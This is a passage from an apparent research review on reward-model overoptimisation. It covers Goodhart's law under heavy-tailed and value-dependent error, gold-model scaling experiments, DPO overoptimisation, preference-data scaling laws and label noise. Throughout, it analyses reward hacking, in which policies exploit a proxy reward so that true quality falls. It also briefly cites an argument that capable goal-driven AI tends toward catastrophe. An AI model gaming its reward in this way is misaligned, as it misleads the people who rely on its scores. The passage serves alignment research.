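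They also used a search algorithm to look for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A policy could gain far more with the same divergence by favouring ordinary answers with high scores, so the search did not find the kind of exploit that heavy tails would allow, where reward rises a lot with little divergence.

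These results are only partly reassuring. A sample of 16,000 contains little information about events much rarer than one in 16,000, and in the Student example the error starts to dominate at about one in 66,000, so the scores in that example would probably pass the same tests. The tests also measured U rather than X. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that U could be light-tailed even if V and X are both heavy-tailed, though they consider this unusual. They also note that their search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

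### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang reached similar conclusions about tails by asking whether score and value are still correlated among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if this correlation falls to about zero, so that further selection is useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, so that further selection is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) redefines the terms mainly by the average of V. The law is weak if this average stays below some level short of the maximum and strong if it falls to the minimum. The paper also adds a *benign* form, in which the correlation vanishes but V still rises towards its maximum.

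| True goal and independent error | Average true value under hard selection | 2024 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Evenly spread goal, exponential error | Levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Evenly spread goal, power-law error | Rises, then falls back to the average | Strong | Weak |
| Both power-law, goal's tail heavier | Rises without limit | None | None |

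A power-law tail falls as a power of x, as in the Student example. The correlation turns negative because an error that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. An option with low V needs a larger error to be selected, so it overshoots by more and ends up with a higher score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the power-law case. If the correlation between score and value is ρ, selecting a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At ρ = 0.9, this means keeping roughly half of all options, and safely selecting the top 1% requires ρ = 0.99995. But they derived the rule for a bounded goal, where options near the top have little room left to improve. Applied to the Student example, it would mean keeping at least 17% of options, even though the average value there rises until only one option in 3,000 is left. In El-Mhamdi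 and Hoang's own example with a power-law goal, stricter selection becomes counterproductive only at about one option in four million.

They also tried log-normal error with an evenly spread goal. Their computations suggested that V rises, falls and then rises to a new high, although they are cautious about the numbers. If the second rise is real, it must eventually reverse, because log-normal error is subexponential and the 2023 theorem implies that the average returns to its starting value.

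### When the error depends on the goal

In a review published with *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the reviewer considers independence implausible. People usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy that works in familiar situations breaks down in others, and the reviewer does not expect such failures to resemble independent noise. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dolls. An expert can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one written to manipulate the expert.

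Thomas and Kwa already conceded in the post that the true value V and the error X will not be independent. They expect ambitious plans to vary more in value and be harder to evaluate, though some very good plans, such as formal proofs, are easy to check. They advise having a reason to believe that errors are light-tailed, that training differs importantly from selection by score, or that the dependence works in one's favour.

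In a comment, Thomas suggested that the favourable theorem might survive if the error were light-tailed at every value of V. Kwa and colleagues later gave a counterexample. V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 for options with V between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. The error is unbiased and light-tailed at every value. But options with exceptional value now have to reach a high score unaided, while mediocre ones can get there by luck. Among options scoring at least 5, average V is about 0.4, compared with about 1.2 if every option had the larger error. Making the scores of the best options perfectly accurate has made selection worse. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average V as 0. It is actually 1, because the luckiest mediocre options tend to be the best of them, but V still stops rising.)

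When the error depends on V, harder selection can also make average V fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this happens even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of V, because its tail is heavier for worse options. In a separate simulation, they chose among 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm using a measure that underestimated how much users' tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the version it ranked highest scored 986 on that goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

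Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse two kinds of dependence between V and X. In one, V and X are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. The average of V among options scoring above t is then close to t·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for large t. This average rises with t whenever V has the larger variance, because a + c is then positive. If X has the larger variance, the average can fall. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, the multiplier on t is −0.25. However, such a proxy is negatively correlated with the goal even before any selection, and a modest amount of fresh data would be enough to detect this.

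In the other case, V is exponential and the error has a power-law tail, with large errors concentrated on options of little value. Average V then falls to zero, its minimum, which independent error could never cause. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because an error of a given size occurs only on options of even lower value.

For trained models, error and true value are not independent even in the simplest case. Squared-loss fitting produces a regression slope of 1, which implies c = −b, a negative covariance between error and true value, and makes the multiplier exactly 1. Calibration at every score would rule out the catastrophic result however heavy the tail of the error. That result therefore requires a model that is badly miscalibrated at the highest scores, where it has seen the fewest examples.

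Dependence between error and true value may also explain why true value has fallen under heavy optimisation in experiments with reward models, even though the tails that Kwa and colleagues measured look light. They suspect that high-error answers activate features of the reward model that people dislike. If so, the harm comes from what those answers contain, and measuring the tail of the scores would not reveal it.

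## Experiments with larger reward models

To test whether a larger reward model reduces the losses from selection, researchers need to compare its scores with the true goal as selection pressure rises. Collecting enough human judgements for this would be expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a gold reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled the training data and defined the true goal, as in the later ensemble experiments by Coste and colleagues.

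### A gold model in place of people

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. All used the architecture of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, with an extra output for the score. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model marked the answer it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 of these comparisons, trained the proxies on 90,000 and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n with up to 60,000 answers, and tracked the gold score.

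One of the questions was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one that a proxy with 12 million parameters scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole. The pothole's gold score was 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge's, even though a sponge is the right answer. The gold model is therefore also fallible, but the experiment defines its scores as correct.

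### How the gold score rises and falls

Single questions are erratic, but the averages over many questions follow smooth curves. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the average gold score of the original policy to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

d(α − β·d) for best-of-n, and

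d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the method and the proxy.

They found these formulas by trial rather than deriving them from theory. They chose the first one using results up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), and it correctly predicted the results of a new experiment up to n = 60,000 (a divergence of about 10). The second formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

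In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 and takes about 1,400 answers to reach. Halving β doubles the peak to 2.5, but reaching it then takes about 200 billion answers, so a modest reduction in β can make overoptimisation irrelevant to anyone using best-of-n. In the reinforcement learning formula, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is also very sensitive to β.

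Larger proxies gave better gold scores with the same policy and the same 90,000 comparisons. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. β fell with size under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. α also changed with size under best-of-n, but a single value fitted proxies of every size under reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise or lower the gold score. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and reached a higher gold peak. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare selection pressure between methods.

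Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so its effect on the gold score was the same as that of stopping early. The paper cautions that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### More comparisons and larger policies

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger models did not need substantially fewer comparisons to start learning. This result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and may be specific to this setup.

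Repeating the same data did not help. Averaged over model sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693.

The researchers suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this. If it is true, a developer can make up for a smaller model by using more data, at least once there is enough data for the model to learn anything.

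Policy size made less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But the two policies had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This held for reward models with 12 million and 3 billion parameters. However, the experiment compared only two policy sizes, and *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a blog post announcing the paper, calls the evidence "very preliminary".

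In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a reward model necessarily compresses complicated human goals into a simple score, and that more capable policies are better at exploiting what the score leaves out. They attribute the compression partly to limited model capacity, which a larger reward model addresses, but also to short context windows and checks that only pass or fail an answer, which it does not.

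### What the two coefficients measure

Gao and colleagues connect their formulas to the four types of Goodhart effect. They model the regressional type as independent normal noise added to the gold score, so, as with the scout's ratings, harder selection can never make the expected gold score fall. (They prove approximately the same for noise confined to a narrow range.)

In this model, both proxy and gold scores should rise almost in proportion to d, because the expected maximum m is between 1.31 and 1.36 times d for n between 50 and a million. The observed proxy scores were roughly linear in d. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest treating the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

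Their regressional model can't account for the fall in the gold score. Independent error with a heavy tail could bring the gold score down from a peak, but not below its starting value. The fitted curves fall below that value once d exceeds α/β for best-of-n and e^(α/β) for reinforcement learning. If the curves hold that far, the error must depend on the quality of the answer.

In the reinforcement learning formula, the logarithm is zero at d = 1, so the gold score there equals α. A constant α therefore means only that reward models of all sizes gave about the same gold score at a KL divergence of 1. It does not establish this reading's claim that larger reward models become more robust in extreme cases without reducing regressional error, so it is not evidence that some error remains with any model.

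A divergence of 1 is an arbitrary reference point. Suppose α is 1 for two reward models, and β is 0.5 for the smaller one and 0.4 for the larger. Measuring KL divergence in units ten times as large would leave both curves unchanged, but α would now be 1.34 for the smaller model and 1.71 for the larger. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope, so a change of units multiplies every α by the same factor. The best-of-n α did vary with the size of the reward model.

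Even if α were truly constant, it would not determine how much regressional error remains, because the proposed measure also depends on the proxy's slope. A larger reward model with the same α but a lower proxy slope would cause less disappointment without choosing better answers.

The way Gao and colleagues scaled the scores causes a further problem. Their labels record which answer is better but not by how much, so a model that ordered every pair correctly could keep lowering its loss by spreading its scores further apart. After the experiments, they rescaled each proxy's scores to match the gold model's degree of confidence on separate comparisons. The rescaling cannot change which answer best-of-n picks, but it removes much of the inflation found in the scout's ratings.

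The rescaled proxies may still have errors like those of the reward model that scored only clarity. Such errors lower the proxy and gold slopes together, so the difference between the slopes does not reveal them. They still cause regret, which a researcher could measure by comparing each winner's gold score with the highest gold score in the same sample.

So the constant α implies that larger reward models offered little advantage under light reinforcement learning, but not that regressional error has a floor, especially since the largest proxy reward model was only half the size of the gold model.

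Gao and colleagues use the same split to predict what happens when developers repeatedly collect fresh labels and train a new reward model. They assume that each of k rounds covers a distance d/k and that α and β stay the same. The gold score then increases by β·d·log k, while the part that depends on α is unchanged. They conclude that repeated training reduces extremal but not regressional Goodhart. The conclusion about regressional Goodhart depends on α staying fixed, but fresh labels add training data and could well improve α.

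A commenter on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* doubted that Goodhart effects separate neatly into terms of a formula. The reply on the paper's behalf was that some regressional error, of the kind in the proof, can be separated cleanly, but the rest is "a bit blurry".

### Conditions that favour capacity

The experiment was in several ways an easy test for larger models. The labels had no systematic error, and they had no random noise because they always favoured the answer that the gold model scored higher. No information was hidden from the proxy, because the gold model's score depended only on text that the proxy also received. The remaining error was the training error that capacity, data and computation are supposed to reduce.

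The gold model also came from the same family as the proxies, and a network can probably imitate another network of the same design more easily than it can imitate people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not apply to real preferences because of similarities between reward models. They say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out the gap between labels and human intent.

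The gold model was larger than any proxy, so the proxies may have been unable to represent it exactly. The labels also made the task harder because they showed only which option won, which is less information than scores provide. Even so, the experiment shows how far capacity can help when the labels are correct.

### More flexibility from the same samples

Even with perfect labels, a more flexible model may not reduce disappointment. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) examined Q-learning's overestimates in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. In one experiment, all ten actions in any given state had the same true value, so no choice could cause regret, and any amount by which the highest estimate exceeded that value was disappointment.

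The states were points on a line. For each of ten actions, the researchers fitted a polynomial to the exact true values at 11 of the 13 whole numbers from −6 to 6, leaving out a different adjacent pair each time. Degree 6 polynomials were too inflexible to match all the sampled values, while degree 9 polynomials were flexible enough but made larger errors between the sampled states. The highest of the ten estimates was above the true value almost everywhere, and the overestimates were larger with degree 9.

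This comparison involves one bell-shaped function and two degrees, so it shows only that extra flexibility can increase overestimation. The overestimation came from estimation error due to too few samples, which denser sampling along the line would reduce. Similarly, the large reward model in the invented example gave more inflated scores than the small one trained on the same data. But it still chose better answers, and larger proxies also did better with the same data in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Their networks had been pretrained on a lot of text, which probably helped them score unfamiliar answers more accurately, whereas a polynomial can swing wildly between distant points.

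Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver also prove a minimum overestimate that holds whatever the source of the errors. If m actions have the same true value and their errors average zero with a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With ten actions and C = 1, the minimum overestimate is one third. Independent standard normal errors would give an average overestimate of 1.54.

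They then tested DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games using a neural network with about 1.5 million parameters. The network was flexible and the games had no randomness, which should have favoured accurate estimates, but DQN still greatly overestimated its future rewards in some games. Where the overestimates were extreme, scores dropped when they began. Double DQN, a form of Double Q-learning that takes its second set of estimates from an older copy of the network, gave more accurate estimates and much higher scores on several games. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy.

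The Atari results are weaker evidence about reward models because DQN learns partly from its own estimates, so one overestimate can spread to others. A reward model trained on human comparisons does not have this feedback loop.

### Larger models trained directly on preferences

Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the language model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained policy and its probability before training as an implicit reward. Making the language model larger therefore enlarges both the policy and the reward model.

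In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven settings for how far each model could move from its original version. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries were better than the ones in the dataset.

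All three methods showed overoptimisation, with win rates rising and then falling as the KL divergence grew. The smallest model did worst and began to decline almost immediately. The largest was less prone to decline, and with IPO it showed little or none. When the limits on divergence were loose, the models often performed best after only a quarter of the training data.

The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support the curve's general shape more than the formula's logarithmic term.

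Smaller models also relied more on length. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone explained notably more of the variation in the implicit reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for larger ones. Penalising length changed the results but did not remove overoptimisation. The researchers suggest that models with limited capacity rely on simple features, which then cause errors on unfamiliar answers.

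Their theoretical explanation is that the training data don't cover every possible answer. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody compares either with C. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time fits these comparisons exactly as well as one that always gives C. A larger model does not by itself settle which policy is better, because the data contain no information about C. In language tasks, almost every possible answer is missing from the comparisons.

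Direct evidence on how overoptimisation changes with model size is still limited. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects reported effects of model size on different risks. For reward hacking and overoptimisation, its table lists only the experiments by Gao, Rafailov and their colleagues, plus an earlier study with the opposite result, in which more capable agents often achieved higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards. That study varied the agents' capability but kept the faulty rewards fixed, so it does not contradict the finding that better reward models help.

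### Which judgements improve with size

Most recent work on larger reward models tests how well they choose between given answers. This shows which errors capacity removes, but not what happens under heavy optimisation. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They labelled the answer with more net votes as the better one.

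The tests were of three types. Adversarial tests contain answers with planted errors, or answers that are well written but irrelevant or incomplete. Models of all three sizes improved steadily on these with more training. Objective tests have verifiable answers, as in mathematics and programming. The smallest model did not improve on any of these, the middle one improved slightly on two but got worse on some harder ones, and the largest improved on all of them. In subjective tests, the model must predict which answer people, or GPT-4 following human guidelines, prefer. More training did not reduce the loss on these for any size, and the 72-billion-parameter model was not noticeably better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

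Wang, Lin and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter models, without the Stack Exchange training, on the same set of about 800,000 comparisons. From the smaller model to the larger, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 79.0% on broad factual and academic questions, but only from 66.2% to 68.1% on predicting the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. On mathematics problems, there was a large gain on one test and almost none on another.

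Style explains some of the lack of progress on subjective tests. The reward models' choices correlated more strongly with length than the human votes did, so the models had added a length bias beyond any in the labels. This added bias generally shrank with larger models and more training data. Early in training, the models were right in 82% of pairs where the better answer was longer, but in only 57% of pairs where it was shorter. Almost all later improvement came from pairs where the better answer was shorter.

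Removing that bias can lower the score on a test whose judges favor long answers. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most subjective tests. It also did better when choosing among 256 answers for Arena Hard, a benchmark whose AI judge favors concise answers. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, its advantage became clear only after an adjustment for length. Even with the style adjustment, more training did not improve the subjective results. The researchers suspect that Stack Exchange voters and the tests' judges favor different things, which would mean the remaining error is in the labels.

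*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives a finer comparison of smaller models, training Qwen3-based reward models on the same 26 million curated comparisons. The table shows accuracy or benchmark scores in percent, which are not directly comparable across rows because the tests differ.

| Kind of judgement | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of Chatbot Arena visitors | 65.3 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
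| Factual accuracy | 58.2 | 65.8 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| Precise instructions | 40.0 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 49.1 |
| Mathematics | 71.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 77.0 |
| Safety | 84.4 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 94.0 |
| Worse answer has the more appealing style | 54.8 | 59.7 | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| Better answer has the more appealing style | 90.3 | 93.0 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| Difficult reasoning | 66.3 | 69.4 | 64.3 | 67.3 |

Judgements of fact and the ability to see past an appealing style improved most. When style favoured the better answer, even the smallest model was right about 90% of the time and extra capacity added little. Difficult reasoning showed no clear trend. Predictions of people's choices improved by 5.3 points, so the flat subjective results in WorldPM are not a general rule. The Skywork researchers used human judgements to help select their data, which may have brought the labels closer to what Chatbot Arena visitors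 want.

Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of capacity. An 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, while a Qwen3 model of the same size, trained on the same comparisons, averaged 79.3. This 6.5-point gap is about three-quarters of the 8.4-point gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 75.2, higher than the 73.8 of the best earlier open reward model with 70 billion parameters, though that model was trained on different data.

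## How far more preference data goes

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made reward models better, but they did not find a simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the true value that optimisation can add grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

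The smaller of log M and K limits the gain, so collecting more comparisons or selecting harder adds little once the other becomes the limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise raising K in step with log M. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many candidates. The gain still grows very slowly, because it depends on M through the square root of log M.

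### The model behind the law

In the theory, there is a large collection of possible answers whose true values are independent and normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is suitable for a given question with probability p. The developer chooses M pairs of answers without knowing their values and learns which answer in each pair is better. A policy then uses these labels to pick a suitable answer. Its gain is the average true value of its pick minus μ. The original policy has zero gain because it picks answers without regard to their value.

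Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain is at most

σ√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The bound holds however the developer uses the labels, so under these assumptions a reward model of any size is subject to it.

The proof has two halves. One limits how far the policy can move, using a standard inequality. For any function f, the average of f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let R be the value of the chosen answer and let f = t(R − μ) for some positive number t. Under the original policy, the choice has nothing to do with value, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

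gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This is true for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Very good answers are rare under the original policy, so a policy that makes them common has to differ greatly from the original.

The other half limits how many answers the data describe. M pairs contain at most 2M different answers, and the labels reveal nothing about the rest, whose expected value stays at μ. So a policy can do no better than to pick the best suitable answer from the pairs, or an average one if all of those are below μ. Let Z be the amount by which this pick exceeds μ. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over all suitable answers in the pairs, because that sum includes the best answer. There are at most 2pM such answers on average, and each contributes e^(t²σ²/2), so

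E[e^(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2).

The exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. The value of t that minimizes this bound gives E[Z] ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to the limit. The developer takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair, which requires no more than M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, the developer can rank 774 answers. If every answer suits every question and K is no constraint, the best of them is worth 3.17σ more than average, compared with an upper bound of 5.16σ. As M grows, the two values stay within a factor of about √2 of each other, because log √M is half of log M.

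Random label errors do not change the shape of the law. Each of the 774 answers is in 773 comparisons, so the share it wins is a good guide to its rank even if many labels are wrong.

The model resembles one in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which argues that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. The paper also concludes that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. Matching K to log M is a milder form of that limit.

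### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 600 answers to each. They divided each prompt's answers into 300 pairs for the gold model to label, and raised M from 600 to 300,000 by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000. Each proxy then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any n.

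For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak across ten dataset sizes, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The difference between √log M and log M was not statistically significant (p = 1.000). The two are hard to distinguish because, over this range, √log M departs from a straight line in log M by at most about 4% of its total rise. For the larger proxies with exact labels, √log M fit significantly better than log M. The results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled answers that approximates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

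In a noisy condition, the gold model's scores determined only the probability of each label, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the exact ones. The researchers ran this condition with the two smaller proxies. √log M explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation, although log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. Aouad and colleagues suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

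The 500-fold increase in data raised √log M from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it another 10%, to 3.91, would take about 4.2 million comparisons, or 14 times as many. The gain changes by different percentages than √log M does, because the fitted line has an intercept. If the line crossed zero at √log M = 2, for example, the gain would have roughly tripled over the experiment, and the next 14-fold increase in data would add 23%.

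The choice between the two formulas matters more for extrapolation. Another thousandfold increase in data would produce a rise about 85% as large as the one in the experiment under √log M, and about 111% as large under log M. Neither formula can hold indefinitely at a fixed n, since no proxy can choose an answer better than the best of the 8,192 answers. Aouad and colleagues did not compare their formula with a curve that levels off, the shape one would expect if the proxy gradually converged on the gold model.

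There are other reasons to be cautious about the match between theory and experiment. The KL divergence for n = 8,192 is about 8.0. If p = 1, K is then the smaller term in the upper bound for any M above about 1,500, so the bound stays at 4.0σ for most of the experiment. The growth observed over that range is consistent with the theory, but the theory predicts it only if p is small. The numbers of prompts and comparisons also rose together, so the experiment cannot show whether 300 more comparisons on an old prompt would help as much as 300 on a new one. The researchers also used gold scores to find the best n, which a developer without a gold model would have to guess.

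### Answers that nobody compared

The theory's main assumption is that the values of different answers are independent. Under this assumption, knowing that one answer is good doesn't help predict the value of any other, however similar, so a capable model has no pattern to learn.

If this assumption were literally true, the proxies would have gained nothing in the experiment, because they chose among new answers to prompts that were not in the training pairs. Even on the training prompts, each answer took part in only one comparison, so the best strategy would be to pick the winner of any pair. That winner would be 0.56σ better than average, and more pairs would not improve on it. The proxies did better with more data, so they must have learned patterns that carry over from one answer to another.

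Aouad and colleagues allow for generalisation through p, which they describe as a stylised measure of how well preference data carry over between prompts. On this reading, an "answer" in the theory stands for a kind of answer, such as code that runs or an essay that ignores the question. If so, the experiment supports the shape of the law but does not test the argument for it.

If value follows a learnable pattern, a given amount of data can limit the model much less. Suppose the earlier linear model, with 1,000 weights, can represent the true value exactly. After training on 300,000 ratings whose noise has the same variance as the true values, its scores correlate with true value at about 0.998, even for answers that nobody has rated. The answer it picks from a billion candidates is worth about 6σ more than average. If the answers' values were independent, no model trained on those ratings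 could expect to beat the best of the 300,000 rated answers, which is worth about 4.6σ more than average. The linear model only needs enough ratings to learn its 1,000 weights accurately, and more data hardly help after that.

Real preference data contain patterns of this kind. In the WorldPM experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board. It predicted the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors with 62.9% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for a model trained on votes from the whole site. Progress may also be uneven. The loss of their 72-billion-parameter model dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million training comparisons, which they interpret as a sign that the model had found a more general representation of preferences.

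We can't tell from the proxies that Aouad and colleagues used how much a more capable model would gain from such patterns. The largest proxy had about seven times as many parameters as the smallest, and the gold model was more than 17 times larger than the largest proxy. The same type of curve fitted all three proxies, but its slope and intercept could differ between them, so a larger model may still get more from each comparison. A stronger test would include proxies as large as the gold model.

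It would also need human labels, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work, because a gold model's labels leave out systematic labelling error.

### Why random mistakes are cheap

Random labeling errors make preference data less informative, but they don't teach the model to prefer the worse answer as long as they flip fewer than half of the labels. Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and someone then flips 30% of the labels at random. A still wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time.

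Flipped labels do shrink the difference between the scores. In the usual formula for training reward models, this difference is the logarithm of the odds that A wins. In this example, it falls from 2.2 to 0.66. Flipping 19% of the labels would halve the original 2.2.

 

In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), flipping 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic preference dataset, lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Halving the average difference between preferred and rejected answers required flipping 16.3% of the labels for one model and 32.6% for a larger one. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that performance held up until 30–40% of labels were flipped. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the labels with arbitrary ones reduced average accuracy on a standard benchmark from 84.3% to 75.7%.

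This tolerance fits with how slowly the gain grows with M. When raters are almost evenly split, a label with a flip rate of q carries about (1 − 2q)² as much information as a clean one. At q = 0.3 that is 16%, so 300,000 noisy labels carry about as much information as 48,000 clean ones. √log M then falls from 3.55 to 3.28, about a quarter of its rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

Labeling mistakes that follow a pattern are much more harmful than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips of preference labels with flips that depend on answer length. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO.

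| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| Depending on length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |

Flipping 10% of the labels according to length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy and argues that real noise is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. Aouad and colleagues' noisy condition is more realistic than uniform flips because close pairs are mislabelled more often, but its mistakes still don't favour any particular kind of answer.

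Even purely random labels may produce partly systematic errors. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a model trained only on random labels ranked answers by length.

### Better labels or more of them

If labels differ in quality, M does not fully measure a dataset. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites. Its accuracy in predicting Chatbot Arena choices was 62.8% with Stack Exchange data, 60.2% with Quora data and 55.1% with Reddit data.

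*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a sharper contrast. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a carefully chosen set of about 80,000 did not improve on the model trained on the smaller set alone. This increase raises √log M by about 0.68, two thirds of the rise in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, so the law would predict a clear gain if the new labels were as good as the old ones. The comparison is rough because the Skywork researchers measured benchmark scores rather than the results of selection. When they checked the pairs and removed doubtful ones, performance kept improving as the dataset grew, and about 290,000 pairs from the checked data were enough to beat the best earlier open model.

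They also reversed labels that had failed their checks. Adding these relabeled pairs to the ones they had kept raised the average score of their 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 2.8 points. Reversing random labels would have added no information, so the original labels on these pairs must have been wrong more often than right.

The way people checked the labels made a large difference to the model's average score. Checks by raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved it by 0.4 points. Giving raters guidelines written for each pair increased the improvement to 1.1 points, and also giving them search engines, code execution and other tools increased it to 3.2 points. In a related test, having language models check the labels without human examples added only 0.1 points.

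### Fresh comparisons from the optimised policy

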